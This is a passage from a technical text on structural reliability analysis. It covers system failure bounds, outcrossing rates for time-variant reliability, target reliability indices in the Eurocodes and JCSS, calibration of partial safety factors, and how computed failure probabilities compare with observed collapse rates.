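| 0.9 | 2.22 to 2.83 × 10⁻³ | 2.63 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ |

Only high correlation has much effect on the series system. Ditlevsen and Madsen find the same for a truss of 13 bars with equal β. If the bar strengths are independent, each bar needs β = 4.57 for the whole truss to reach β = 4, and the truss's β barely changes for correlations up to about 0.5 or 0.6.

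*System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning* (Ditlevsen, 1982) reports that the bounds are very narrow for highly reliable systems when most correlations are below about 0.5. For higher correlations, the paper applies the bounds conditionally, which makes them narrow again.

### Parallel systems and the joint design point

For the parallel system, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 makes failure about 6,000 times more likely. An analyst who assumes that backup components fail independently can therefore underestimate the failure probability by orders of magnitude. Bounds are also less useful here, because even if we know the probability that each pair of modes occurs together, the probability that all three occur could be anywhere from zero to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵.

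FORM also has to linearise the limit states at a different point, the joint design point, which is the nearest point to the origin at which all the modes fail. In the three-state example, it is 3.67 from the origin. At the design point of one mode, the other two have Z = 1.5, only halfway to failure. The joint design point coincides with an individual design point only if all the other modes have also failed there.

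When the limit-state surfaces are curved, the estimate can depend strongly on where they are linearised. Suppose a parallel system has two inputs and two failure modes, one occurring when u₁ ≥ 3 + 0.05u₂² and the other when u₂ ≥ 3 + 0.05u₁². The individual design points are (3, 0) and (0, 3). The tangents at these points are perpendicular, so they give a failure probability of Φ(−3)² = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The joint design point is (3.68, 3.68), where the surfaces have curved away from those tangents. Linearising there gives reliability indices of 2.18 and a correlation of −0.65, and hence a probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁹. Numerical integration gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, so the estimate from the individual design points is almost 300 times too high.

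If the coefficient 0.05 is raised to 0.1, the two modes can never occur together, so there is no joint design point. Linearising at the individual points still gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Song warns that curvature can cause huge errors and that the joint design point may be hard to find or may not exist.

The search for a joint design point minimises |u| subject to every gᵢ(u) ≤ 0. *Optimization algorithms for calculation of the joint design point* (1992) compares three specialised algorithms with general-purpose optimisers and finds one of them particularly stable and fast. Usually only some of the limit state surfaces pass through the point, because the other modes have already failed there. *Reliability-Based Optimization of Series Systems of Parallel Systems* includes only these active limit states in its estimate and computes their indices at the joint design point. A system with several cut sets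 needs a separate search for each.

### Bounds from partial information

Sometimes the analyst knows only some of the pair probabilities, or the system is neither series nor parallel. Song and Der Kiureghian (2003), in *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming*, showed how to find bounds in these cases:

1. List every combination of failed and working components. With n components there are 2ⁿ combinations, and exactly one of them occurs.
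2. Treat the probability of each combination as an unknown. The unknowns cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Write each known fact as a constraint. For example, the probabilities of all combinations in which component 1 has failed must add up to p₁.
4. Add up the unknowns for the combinations in which the system fails. Find the smallest and largest values that this sum can take under the constraints.

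Both the sum and the constraints are linear, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem. Listing the combinations also prevents a mistake that Haukaas describes. To stop the cut sets {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4} from overlapping, an analyst might count {3, 4} only when component 1 works. That count would miss the case where 1, 3 and 4 fail but 2 works.

In the three-state series example, the constraints leave one unknown, the probability that all three modes occur. It can range from zero to 8.19 × 10⁻⁵, which reproduces the pairwise bounds of 3.80 × 10⁻³ and 3.89 × 10⁻³. If the joint probability of modes 2 and 3 is also unknown, these modes might overlap almost completely, so the lower bound falls to 2.62 × 10⁻³. The upper bound stays the same.

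The method gives the narrowest bounds that the information allows, whatever the order of the components. It also accepts inequalities, such as an upper limit on one component's failure probability. Song applies it to the failure of an electrical substation in an earthquake. The substation has 12 components and 25 cut sets. Monte Carlo simulation of the complete model gives a failure probability of 0.0752.

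| Information about the components | Bounds from single and pair probabilities | Bounds with triples added |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0436 to 0.146 | 0.0616 to 0.0942 |
| Nothing about the tie breaker | 0.0436 to 0.146 | 0.0615 to 0.0943 |
| Nothing about one circuit breaker | 0.0267 to 0.147 | 0.0395 to 0.1360 |
| That circuit breaker fails with probability at most 0.01 | 0.0267 to 0.0995 | 0.0395 to 0.0701 |

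Data on the circuit breaker would narrow the bounds considerably here, but data on the tie breaker would be almost useless. The circuit breaker in the last row is much more reliable than the one in the complete model, which fails with a probability of about 0.09. Single-component probabilities alone are of little use because they only show that the system's failure probability is between 10⁻¹² and 0.202.

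The number of unknowns doubles with each component. Twelve components give 4,096 unknowns, while a network of four substations with 59 components gives 5.76 × 10¹⁷. Song reduces that problem to 35 smaller ones, the largest with 32,768 unknowns, by first finding bounds for groups of components. In *A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming*, Chang and Mori (2014) object that suitable groups can be difficult or impossible to choose, and they propose a relaxed version of the linear programme. In *Bounds on Reliability of Larger Systems by Linear Programming*, Byun and Song (2020) solve a series of smaller integer problems instead. This saves memory but takes more computation, and the main limit becomes the number of constraints rather than the number of components.

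### Missing modes and curved surfaces

All these bounds cover only the failure modes the analyst has listed. In the earlier two-margin example, an analyst who has found only the design point at (0, 5) gets two identical bounds, both 110 times too low. Narrow bounds therefore do not show that the list is complete.

Bounds computed from FORM results apply to the linearised system and may not hold for the true one. Suppose each surface in the three-state example bends away from the origin in one direction with a curvature of 0.2. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's SORM formula then gives each mode a probability of 1.05 × 10⁻³ instead of 1.35 × 10⁻³. Even the sum of the three, 3.15 × 10⁻³, is below the pairwise lower bound of 3.80 × 10⁻³.

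Ditlevsen and Madsen suggest moving each flat surface to the distance given by its curvature-corrected index, which would remove most of this error. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the single and pair probabilities by sampling the real limit state functions. The inequalities hold for any events and any input distribution, so the resulting bounds apply to the true system, apart from sampling error and any failure modes the analysis missed.

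## Failure at any moment during a period of operation

In the examples so far, each set of inputs gives a single value of g. For a building in a gale, g changes from moment to moment, so there are two failure probabilities. The instantaneous failure probability is the chance that g(t) ≤ 0 at a given time t. The period failure probability is the chance that g(t) ≤ 0 at any time between 0 and T, or equivalently that the smallest g(t) in the period is zero or negative. Marelli, Schär and Sudret (2026) call this probability cumulative in *Time-variant reliability using time-dependent surrogate models*. Engineers usually need the period probability because design codes set targets for a reference period.

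Some problems of failure over a period need no new theory. If the load is constant and the strength only decreases, the structure fails by time T exactly when it is in a failed state at T. If the strength is constant and the load fluctuates, the load history can be replaced with its maximum over the period, provided that the distribution of the maximum is known (tutorial from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, JCSS, 2024). If both fluctuate randomly, the problem usually requires simulation or the crossing theory described below.

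In principle, failure at any moment during a period is a series system with one limit state per instant. Der Kiureghian (2024), in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*, applies the first-order system formula to a set of instants. Apart from FORM's own error, this gives a lower bound on the failure probability, because it leaves out failures that occur only between those instants. But covering every step of a ten-minute period at 50 steps per second would require computing a normal probability in 30,000 dimensions.

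### Rice's formula

Crossing theory counts how often the system passes from safe to failed. The average number of such passages per unit time is the outcrossing rate ν. Suppose that failure means a displacement X(t) above a threshold b, so that g(t) = b − X(t). In a short time dt, a displacement with upward velocity v rises by v·dt, so it crosses b only if it starts between b − v·dt and b. If f(x, v) is the joint density of displacement and velocity, the probability of a crossing is

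∫ f(b, v) · v dt dv, taken over all v > 0.

Dividing by dt gives the formula that Stephen Rice published in 1944, which lecture notes from Seoul National University derive in the same way:

ν = ∫ v f(b, v) dv, taken from v = 0 to ∞.

For a stationary Gaussian process with mean zero, the integral has a simple solution. The variance of X does not change with time, so X and its velocity are uncorrelated. They are also jointly normal, which makes them independent. The density of X at b is exp(−b²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation of the displacement. The average of v over upward velocities, counting downward ones as zero, is σᵥ/√(2π), where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the velocity. Multiplying the two gives

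ν = (σᵥ/2πσ) exp(−b²/2σ²) = ν₀ exp(−β²/2).

Here ν₀ is the rate of upward crossings through zero, and β = b/σ is the reliability index at any single instant.

### From a crossing rate to a probability

A system fails during the period if it starts in a failed state or crosses into failure at least once. The probability of at least one crossing cannot exceed the expected number of crossings. This gives an upper bound, where p₀ is the failure probability at time 0:

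pf ≤ p₀ + ∫ ν(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to T.

If crossings occur independently of each other, their number has a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is exp(−∫ν dt). The Poisson approximation is therefore

pf ≈ p₀ + 1 − exp(−∫ ν(t) dt).

A structure sways once per second, with a damping ratio of 5%, under random forcing with no preferred frequency (white noise). Its displacement crosses zero upwards once per second on average. If the failure threshold is five standard deviations, the instantaneous failure probability is Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The displacement crosses the threshold upwards at a rate of exp(−12.5) = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per second, so the expected number of crossings in 600 seconds is 2.2 × 10⁻³. The upper bound and the Poisson approximation both give a period failure probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is about 7,800 times the instantaneous one. The generalised reliability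 index falls from 5 to 2.84.

Dividing the instantaneous probability by the crossing rate gives the average time spent above the threshold per crossing, which is 0.077 seconds. A simulation that checked for failure only once per second would therefore miss more than nine in ten failures.

The two formulas differ more over longer periods. For ten hours, the upper bound (the expected number of crossings) is 0.134 and the Poisson approximation gives 0.126. For a hundred hours, the upper bound is 1.34, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the Poisson approximation gives 0.74. If the structure can fail by swaying too far in either direction, the crossing rate doubles.

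### PHI2: a crossing rate from two FORM analyses

Rice's formula needs the joint density of the response and its velocity, which analysts rarely have for a complicated limit state. The PHI2 method of Andrieu-Renaud, Sudret and Lemaire (2004), in *The PHI2 method*, needs only ordinary FORM results. It treats a crossing as a parallel system with two conditions, safe at time t and failed at t + Δt:

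ν(t) ≈ Φ₂(β(t), −β(t + Δt); −α(t)·α(t + Δt)) / Δt.

The correlation has a minus sign because one condition is safety and the other is failure.

UQ[py]Lab's *Reliability*, a worked example for a software package, tests PHI2 on a case with a known answer. A resistance with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.3 falls by 0.01 per unit of time. The stress fluctuates around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation length of 10. With Δt = 0.001, PHI2 gives an initial crossing rate of 6.3891 × 10⁻⁵, compared with the exact 6.3889 × 10⁻⁵.

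Real models are less forgiving about the time step. When β hardly changes, the formula reduces to exp(−β²/2) · θ/(2πΔt), where θ is the angle through which the direction vector α turns during Δt. For the swaying structure, this causes trouble at both ends:

- If Δt is too long, the system can cross into failure and return before the second analysis. A step of 0.01 seconds makes the rate 0.4% too low, a step of 0.1 seconds makes it 30% too low, and a step of one second makes it about 14 times too low.
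- If Δt is too short, θ is smaller than the error in the design-point searches. In 0.001 seconds, α turns by only 0.0063 radians. If each search ends 0.01 radians from the true direction, with unrelated errors, the calculated angle is about 0.015 and the rate is 2.5 times too high.

*Analytical derivation of the outcrossing rate in time-variant reliability problems* (2008) replaces the two-variable probability with an analytical expression, known as PHI2+:

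ν = |α′| φ(β) Ψ(β′/|α′|), with Ψ(y) = φ(y) − yΦ(−y).

The primes denote rates of change with time. This version avoids evaluating Φ₂ at a correlation close to −1, where rounding errors matter most. Inaccurate searches still distort it because it needs the rate at which α turns. Repeating the calculation with half and double the time step shows whether the result is stable.

### Clustered crossings

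The Poisson approximation fails when one crossing makes another likely soon afterwards. A lightly damped structure that has just reached the threshold swings back almost as far on its next cycle. In the example with 5% damping, a structure displaced by exactly five standard deviations has a 2.4% chance of being above that level one cycle later. With 0.5% damping, the chance is 27%.

Clustering makes the Poisson estimate too high, because a structure that fails on the first crossing of a cluster cannot fail again on the second. If crossings came in pairs on average, the ten-minute failure probability would halve to 1.1 × 10⁻³. The upper bound remains valid. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues review corrections for clustering in *First excursion probability of dynamical systems*. Some treat crossings as a Markov process, in which the chance of the next crossing depends on the current one, and others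 model the clusters directly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues consider the Poisson assumption acceptable for high thresholds, but not for directly modelling the response of nonlinear systems or systems under non-Gaussian loads.

### Inputs that stay fixed during the period

Slow random inputs cause a larger error. A structure's strength, for example, may be uncertain, but it does not change from one second to the next. A weak structure may cross the threshold hundreds of times, while a strong one may never cross it. Averaging the crossing rate over all possible strengths before applying the Poisson formula spreads the weak structures' crossings over strong ones that would have none.

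To correct this, the analyst fixes the slow inputs at values x, computes the conditional failure probability p(x) for the period with the Poisson formula, and only then averages p(x) over the distribution of x. *Monte Carlo Integration with adaptive variance selection* (2019) does this for oscillators with random parameters.

Suppose the threshold in the swaying example is itself normal, with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, measured in standard deviations of the displacement.

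| Period | Expected crossings | Poisson with the average rate | Poisson for each threshold, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| 10 hours | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.013 |

The usual formula's estimate is too high by a factor of nearly two over ten minutes. Over ten hours, the factor is almost nine, even though crossings still look rare on average.

When there are many slow inputs x, the final averaging of p(x) over them can be treated as another reliability problem. The analyst can add one standard normal input u₀ and define g = u₀ − Φ⁻¹(p(x)). For fixed x, g is zero or negative with probability p(x), so applying FORM or design-point sampling to g can estimate the overall failure probability.

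In *Evaluating the exact value of failure probability based on conditional outcrossing rate*, Zhang, Lu and Zhao (2023) test conditioning using the example of a steel tube whose strength falls by 2% of its initial value each year. The tube's dimensions, initial strength and three of its loads are random but constant over time, while a twisting load fluctuates. Over five years, Monte Carlo estimates of the failure probability fell between the upper and lower bounds calculated with conditioning. PHI2+ without conditioning gave a probability well above the upper bound.

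Zhang and colleagues attribute that gap to treating the constant inputs as independent at different instants, which creates crossings that could not happen. Conditioning alone cannot explain it, since averaging the conditional crossing rates gives the same expected number of crossings as the unconditional rate. An analyst can avoid the impossible crossings without conditioning, as UQ[py]Lab does by using a single resistance variable in both FORM analyses, but the Poisson error in the table would remain.

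### The likeliest noise history that causes failure

For a vibrating structure, the uncertain inputs include the whole history of the load. The analyst can divide this history into short pulses and represent each by an independent standard normal variable uᵢ. The design point is then a load history, called the design-point excitation. Koo, Der Kiureghian and Fujimura (2005), in *Design-point excitation for non-linear random vibrations*, define it as the load history most likely to cause the event of interest, such as the structure's response reaching a threshold at a set time.

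If the structure is linear and the load is Gaussian with mean zero, the displacement at time t is a weighted sum of the pulses, X(t) = a(t)·u. Each weight aᵢ(t) is the displacement at time t caused by a unit pulse at time tᵢ. The limit state surface b − a(t)·u = 0 is flat, so no search is necessary:

β = b/|a(t)|, u* = b·a(t)/|a(t)|².

The design-point excitation under white noise is therefore the structure's response to a single pulse, reversed in time and scaled. In the swaying example, it starts very weak and pushes in rhythm with the structure, doubling in strength about every 2.2 seconds. Pushes more than 15 seconds before the failure hardly matter because damping removes their effect. With pulses every 0.02 seconds, none in this history exceeds about 0.73 standard deviations, but hundreds of them, timed to the structure's motion, together make the failure a five-standard-deviation event.

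### Sampling from many failure histories

Each instant has its own design-point excitation, so a sampler centred on the history for t = 300 seconds would seldom produce a failure at t = 100. *On the solution of first-excursion failure problem for linear systems* (2000) emphasises that many neighbouring design points contribute to the failure probability besides the nearest one. Au and Beck, in *First Excursion Probabilities for Linear Systems by Very Efficient Importance Sampling*, build their sampling density from all of these "elementary failure regions", one for each response and instant. This is the mixture of ideal densities described earlier for flat boundaries. For a single response, the procedure is:

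1. Compute βᵢ, αᵢ and Pᵢ = Φ(−βᵢ) for every time step, using the structure's response to a unit pulse.
2. Choose a time step at random, with probability proportional to Pᵢ.
3. Draw an ordinary load history u, then replace its component along αᵢ with a draw from the part of the normal distribution above βᵢ. The structure now fails at the chosen step.
4. Compute the full response, count the number M of time steps above the threshold, and average ΣPᵢ/M over many histories.

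In the ten-minute example, ΣPᵢ is 30,000 × 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ = 8.6 × 10⁻³. A failing history stays above the threshold for about four steps on average, which reduces the estimate to about 2.2 × 10⁻³. A few dozen histories give a coefficient of variation of 10%, compared with about 45,000 for plain Monte Carlo. The method also handles clusters of crossings correctly, since a history with several crossings has a larger M.

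### What nonlinear systems lose

The closed form depends on both the structure and the load. Even for a linear structure, *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026) has to search for each design point iteratively, because its wind load adds a small quadratic term to the response.

When the structure itself is nonlinear, the design-point excitation changes shape with the threshold, and finding it may require the gradient of the response with respect to every pulse. Finding it is easier for a single mass on a nonlinear elastic spring with viscous damping under white noise, because the most likely path to the threshold is the free vibration after release from that threshold, reversed in time. Yielding structures lack this time-reversal symmetry because their response depends on past loading. Alibrandi and Der Kiureghian,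 in *Model Correction Factor Method for Non-linear Stochastic Dynamic Analysis*, offer a search that needs no gradients.

Once the search has found the design point, the tail-equivalent linearisation method constructs a linear system with the same design point. Der Kiureghian shows that this linear system's failure probability equals FORM's estimate for the nonlinear system at the chosen threshold. For steady random vibration, one design point per threshold is enough, and multiplying the load by c divides β by c. Broccardo and Der Kiureghian (2012) extend the method to several simultaneous random loads.

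However, the real limit state surface is now curved, so the probability at each instant is only an approximation. Der Kiureghian argues that the surface tends to be flat in most directions, since only pulses shortly before the target time affect the response much. He also lists cases that remain difficult, including degrading structures, rapidly changing loads, and material models with abrupt yielding, which need smoothing before the method works at all.

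Sampling can correct for the curvature. *Time-variant reliability* (Bucher and Macke, 2002) presents an importance sampling approach based on FORM for linear and nonlinear systems. The analyst no longer has the guarantee in step 3 that every history fails, or the exact Pᵢ that made the weights simple.

Marelli and colleagues instead replace the simulator with a surrogate that predicts the response at each moment from the recent past. They avoid fitting the maximum response directly because taking a maximum makes the function nonsmooth. Trained on a sample chosen to overrepresent extreme loads, their surrogates accurately estimated the probability of failure during a period of operation for a car suspension and a yielding oscillator.

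## Setting a target, and what a computed failure probability means

A designer who has computed β still has to decide whether it is high enough. Vrouwenvelder explains in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that most design codes do not deal with acceptable risk directly. Code writers sort failures by their consequences, choose a minimum β for each class and convert it into safety factors, so an engineer can design a beam without calculating any probabilities.

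### Recommended values

EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, has three consequence classes:

| Consequences | Example | β over 50 years | β over one year | pf over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | farm building | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Medium | house or office | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| High | grandstand | 4.3 | 5.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

For an ordinary building, an annual failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ gives a failure probability of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ over 50 independent years. That is a β of 3.83, so the two targets agree. But the years are not fully independent, because a building's strength carries over from one year to the next. In the extreme case, a building either fails in its first year or never fails, and β is the same for one year as for 50. A building with a β of 4 would then meet the 50-year target but miss the one-year target.

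The second generation of the Eurocodes keeps the target of 3.8 over 50 years. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) use this target to assess the codes' safety factors in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*. Targets and load factors were still under debate when Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) proposed their own method in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*.

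The international standard ISO 2394 and the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) share a different set of one-year targets, which JCSS's *Target Reliability* calls tentative:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The β of 4.2 applies to the most common design situation. It allows a yearly failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the EN 1990 figure for an ordinary building. Over 50 independent years, it corresponds to a β of 3.2, compared with 3.8 in EN 1990.

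### Consequences and the cost of safety

JCSS measures consequences by the ratio ρ of total cost (construction plus failure) to construction cost. Consequences are minor if ρ is below about 2, moderate from 2 to 5 (offices and apartment buildings) and large from 5 to 10 (main bridges and hospitals). Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

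The targets come from minimising the total expected cost. Köhler (2025), in *Target Reliability II*, outlines the calculation for a strength and a yearly maximum load with coefficients of variation of 15% and 30%. If both are lognormal, making the structure 1% stronger raises β by about 0.03. At the optimum, the cost of a little more strength equals the expected loss that it prevents, which gives

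φ(β) = 0.33 · c · (γ + ω) / ρ.

Here 1% more strength adds c% to the construction cost, γ is the interest rate, and ω is the yearly rate at which owners replace obsolete structures. For c = 0.01, γ + ω = 5% and ρ = 4, the best β is 4.3. It falls to 3.7 if extra strength costs ten times as much, and rises to 4.8 if it costs a tenth as much. The formula reproduces the pattern of the table, though not every value in it.

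The same reasoning explains why JCSS accepts lower targets for existing structures, which are expensive to strengthen. *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) estimates that almost 2.1 million of Switzerland's 2.5 million structures would need strengthening to meet the earthquake loads in current codes, at a cost of tens or hundreds of billions of euros. JCSS also lowers the target when loads or strengths vary by more than 40%, because high reliability is then very expensive. It asks for a higher target when a part would break without warning or when several failure modes are equally important.

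The β that minimizes cost may not protect lives well enough. *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* therefore adds a minimum β based on what society is willing to pay to save a life. The formula for this minimum replaces the monetary loss with the expected number of deaths multiplied by that amount. Designers would then use whichever β is higher.

Consequence classes are coarse, and β does not measure how bad a failure would be. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (Leblouba, Barakat and Awad, 2025) compares two systems, each with a failure probability of about 0.01 and a β of about 2.33. In one, the load includes rare extremes. When that system fails, the load exceeds the strength by 2.08 units on average, compared with 1.01 for the other.

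### From a target to a partial safety factor

Engineers usually check a design with partial safety factors. They divide a cautious strength value, rₖ, by one factor and multiply a cautious load value, sₖ, by another:

rₖ/γ_M ≥ γ_Q · sₖ.

The factors come from the design point. At u* = βα, each input has a definite value, and a structure that just survives this combination of values has approximately the required β. The difficulty is that α differs from one structure to the next, and finding it takes a FORM analysis. EN 1990 avoids this by fixing the sensitivity factors at 0.8 for strength and −0.7 for load. Its sign convention is the reverse of the one used so far, in which α points towards failure. The design values are therefore

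r_d = F_R⁻¹(Φ(−0.8β)) and s_d = F_S⁻¹(Φ(0.7β)),

and the partial factors are γ_M = rₖ/r_d and γ_Q = s_d/sₖ.

Take a glued-timber beam that carries furniture and people, with input distributions from Köhler and colleagues. The strength is lognormal with mean 1 and a coefficient of variation of 15%. Its characteristic value, which 5% of beams fall below, is 0.774. For β = 3.8, the design strength lies 3.04 standard deviations down in standard normal space:

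r_d = exp(−0.011 − 3.04 × 0.149) = 0.628,
γ_M = 0.774/0.628 = 1.23.

The Eurocode factor is 1.25. Köhler and colleagues also assume a 10% uncertainty in the formula that predicts the beam's capacity, and including it would raise the calculated factor to 1.36.

The largest load in 50 years has a Gumbel distribution, which is common for maxima, with mean 1 and a coefficient of variation of 26%. A point 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 standard deviations above the mean in standard normal space corresponds to a load of 2.01. The characteristic load is 1.35, so γ_Q = 2.01/1.35 = 1.49, compared with 1.5 in the Eurocode.

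If the beam meets these requirements exactly, FORM gives a β of 3.74, close to the target. The actual direction vector is about (−0.45, 0.89), so the fixed values overstate the role of strength and understate that of load, but the two errors nearly cancel in this example.

They do not always cancel. For normal strength and load, the fixed factors multiply the target β by

(0.8σ_R + 0.7σ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²).

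The resulting β exceeds the target by at most 6%, which happens when the two standard deviations are similar. EN 1990 allows the fixed values when σ_S/σ_R is between 0.16 and 7.6. At the upper limit of that range, β is 3.03 and the failure probability is about 17 times the target.

### Calibration to existing practice

American codes use a similar format, load and resistance factor design, which *Reliability-Based Performance Indicators for Structural Members* describes as dominant in the development of current codes. In a 1980 study for the National Bureau of Standards, Bruce Ellingwood and colleagues based its targets on existing practice rather than on an acceptable probability of collapse. They computed β for designs that satisfied the codes of the time and set targets close to typical values: 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes.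 They then chose load factors that brought new designs as close as possible to these targets.

A steel beam shows what calibration changes. The older rule required a nominal strength of 1.67(D + L), where D is the dead load and L the live load. The newer rule requires (1.2D + 1.6L)/0.9. Suppose the mean strength is 7% above nominal and the mean dead load 5% above, while the mean live load equals its nominal value. The coefficients of variation are 13%, 10% and 25%. A simple index for the ratio of strength R to total load Q is

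β ≈ ln(R̄/Q̄) / √(V_R² + V_Q²),

where the bars denote means and V is the coefficient of variation.

| Live load divided by dead load | β under the older rule | β under the newer rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The older rule made beams with mostly dead load much safer than those with mostly live load, because it ignored that dead load is easier to predict. The newer rule gives both nearly the same β and requires 15% less strength in the beam with mostly dead load. But the general level of β comes from past practice, which engineers judged acceptable because few structures had collapsed.

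Köhler and colleagues examined the Eurocodes in the same way, using 810 design cases covering nine combinations of material and failure mode. Each country chooses one of three formulas for combining loads. The formulas gave average 50-year β values of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, all below the target of 3.8. With the formula that gave the highest average, individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, and the failure probabilities at those two extremes differ by a factor of about 2,400.

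Much of this variation arises because one factor of 1.5 covers wind, snow and floor loads, although they are not equally uncertain. Köhler and colleagues searched for factors that minimise the squared deviations from the target. Their search lowered the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19 and raised those for wind, snow and floor loads to 1.94, 2.35 and 1.60. With these factors, the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

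They advise caution about the averages, which depend on the assumed models, and note that countries using the less demanding formulas have reported no higher failure rates. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* also found wide scatter, but its average β was generally above the target. The two studies therefore differ on whether the average design under the same family of codes meets the target.

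### How much depends on the assumed tail

The choice of distribution is one reason for such disagreements. Suppose a structure with a known capacity carries a load with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The table gives the probability that the load exceeds the capacity under three distributions with this mean and standard deviation.

| Capacity | Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Lognormal | Gumbel |
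|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| 160 | 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0067 | 0.012 |
| 180 | 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 194 | 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |

At a capacity of 194, the normal distribution gives a failure probability exactly equal to the EN 1990 one-year target. The lognormal gives a probability about 220 times as high, and the Gumbel about 1,000 times as high.

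Fifty years of measurements would not be enough to tell which distribution is right. The expected number of yearly maxima above 140 is 1.1 for the normal distribution, 1.8 for the lognormal and 2.1 for the Gumbel, and a record with one or two such years fits all three. JCSS's *Annex D* concludes that reducing this uncertainty substantially would take an unrealistic amount of data. Even a long record might not help, because the climate or the building's use may have changed over that time.

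JCSS responds by standardising the distribution types, as Ditlevsen and Madsen recommend, but this does not make the chosen tail correct. JCSS acknowledges that its code mostly treats each distribution type as known, which leaves out part of the uncertainty.

### Human error

JCSS's failure probabilities also exclude gross errors, such as a wrong load in a calculation or missing reinforcement. Surveys commonly attribute about 70% to 90% of structural failures to human error. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues argue that structures do not usually fail because of a chance peak in a conventional load, which is the case most reliability calculations describe.

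The share varies with the period, the country and the classification method. Proske reports that lack of knowledge caused more than half of bridge collapses before 1900 and causes practically none today, while the share from natural hazards rose from 5% to 30%. He finds that in industrialised countries, poor design and quality control now play a minor role, and floods cause most bridge collapses. But an investigator could also classify some flood collapses as human error, if the designer underestimated the river or made the foundations too shallow.

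If errors cause 80% of failures and the calculation leaves them out, the actual failure rate is five times pf even when everything else in the model is right. Errors also limit how much a higher β can lower the total failure rate. Suppose the yearly failure rate is 1 × 10⁻⁶ from chance and 4 × 10⁻⁶ from errors. Reducing pf tenfold lowers the total only from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, unless the extra strength also helps the structure survive mistakes. Spending the same money on better checking for errors might save more lives than adding strength.

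*Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability* (1985) tries to include human error in the calculated failure probability. It treats each check of a design as a trial that either finds an error or misses it, and allows for uncertainty about how good the checking is. For example, an office's checks might find 90% of errors or only 50%, with equal probability. The average is 70%, so two independent checks would miss 9% of errors. If the same office carries out both, they would miss 13%, because when the first check misses an error, the office's checking is probably poor and the second check is more likely to miss it too.

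*Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) proposes stating safety as two numbers, the theoretical failure probability and a measure of how prone the structure is to gross errors, and rejects combining everything into one probability. Keeping the numbers separate prevents judgements about errors from being hidden in a seemingly precise pf, but it gives designers no rule for trading one number against the other.

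### Computed and observed failure rates

Proske compares published failure probabilities with the rate at which structures have collapsed. The figures below are medians per year, and those for buildings exclude earthquakes and floods.

| Structure | Computed pf | Observed collapse rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Dams | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 |
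| Tunnels | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Buildings | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| Stadiums | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 |
| Wind turbines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 |

The printed ratio for stadiums is 2.5, but dividing the two medians gives 8.5. Proske puts the typical ratio at about 2 and attributes the difference to implicit safety, meaning quality control and cautious assumptions left out of the calculations. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) studies how to include this safety explicitly in design codes.

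The medians agree more closely than the tail calculations would suggest, but the values behind them vary widely. For buildings, *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) uses 21 publications with failure probabilities from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 0.2 per year. Proske and Schmid caution that this sample does not represent the building stock. Including earthquakes and floods raises the computed median to 6 × 10⁻⁴ and the observed rate to between 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁴, so the ratio of computed to observed could be anywhere from 0.9 to 60.

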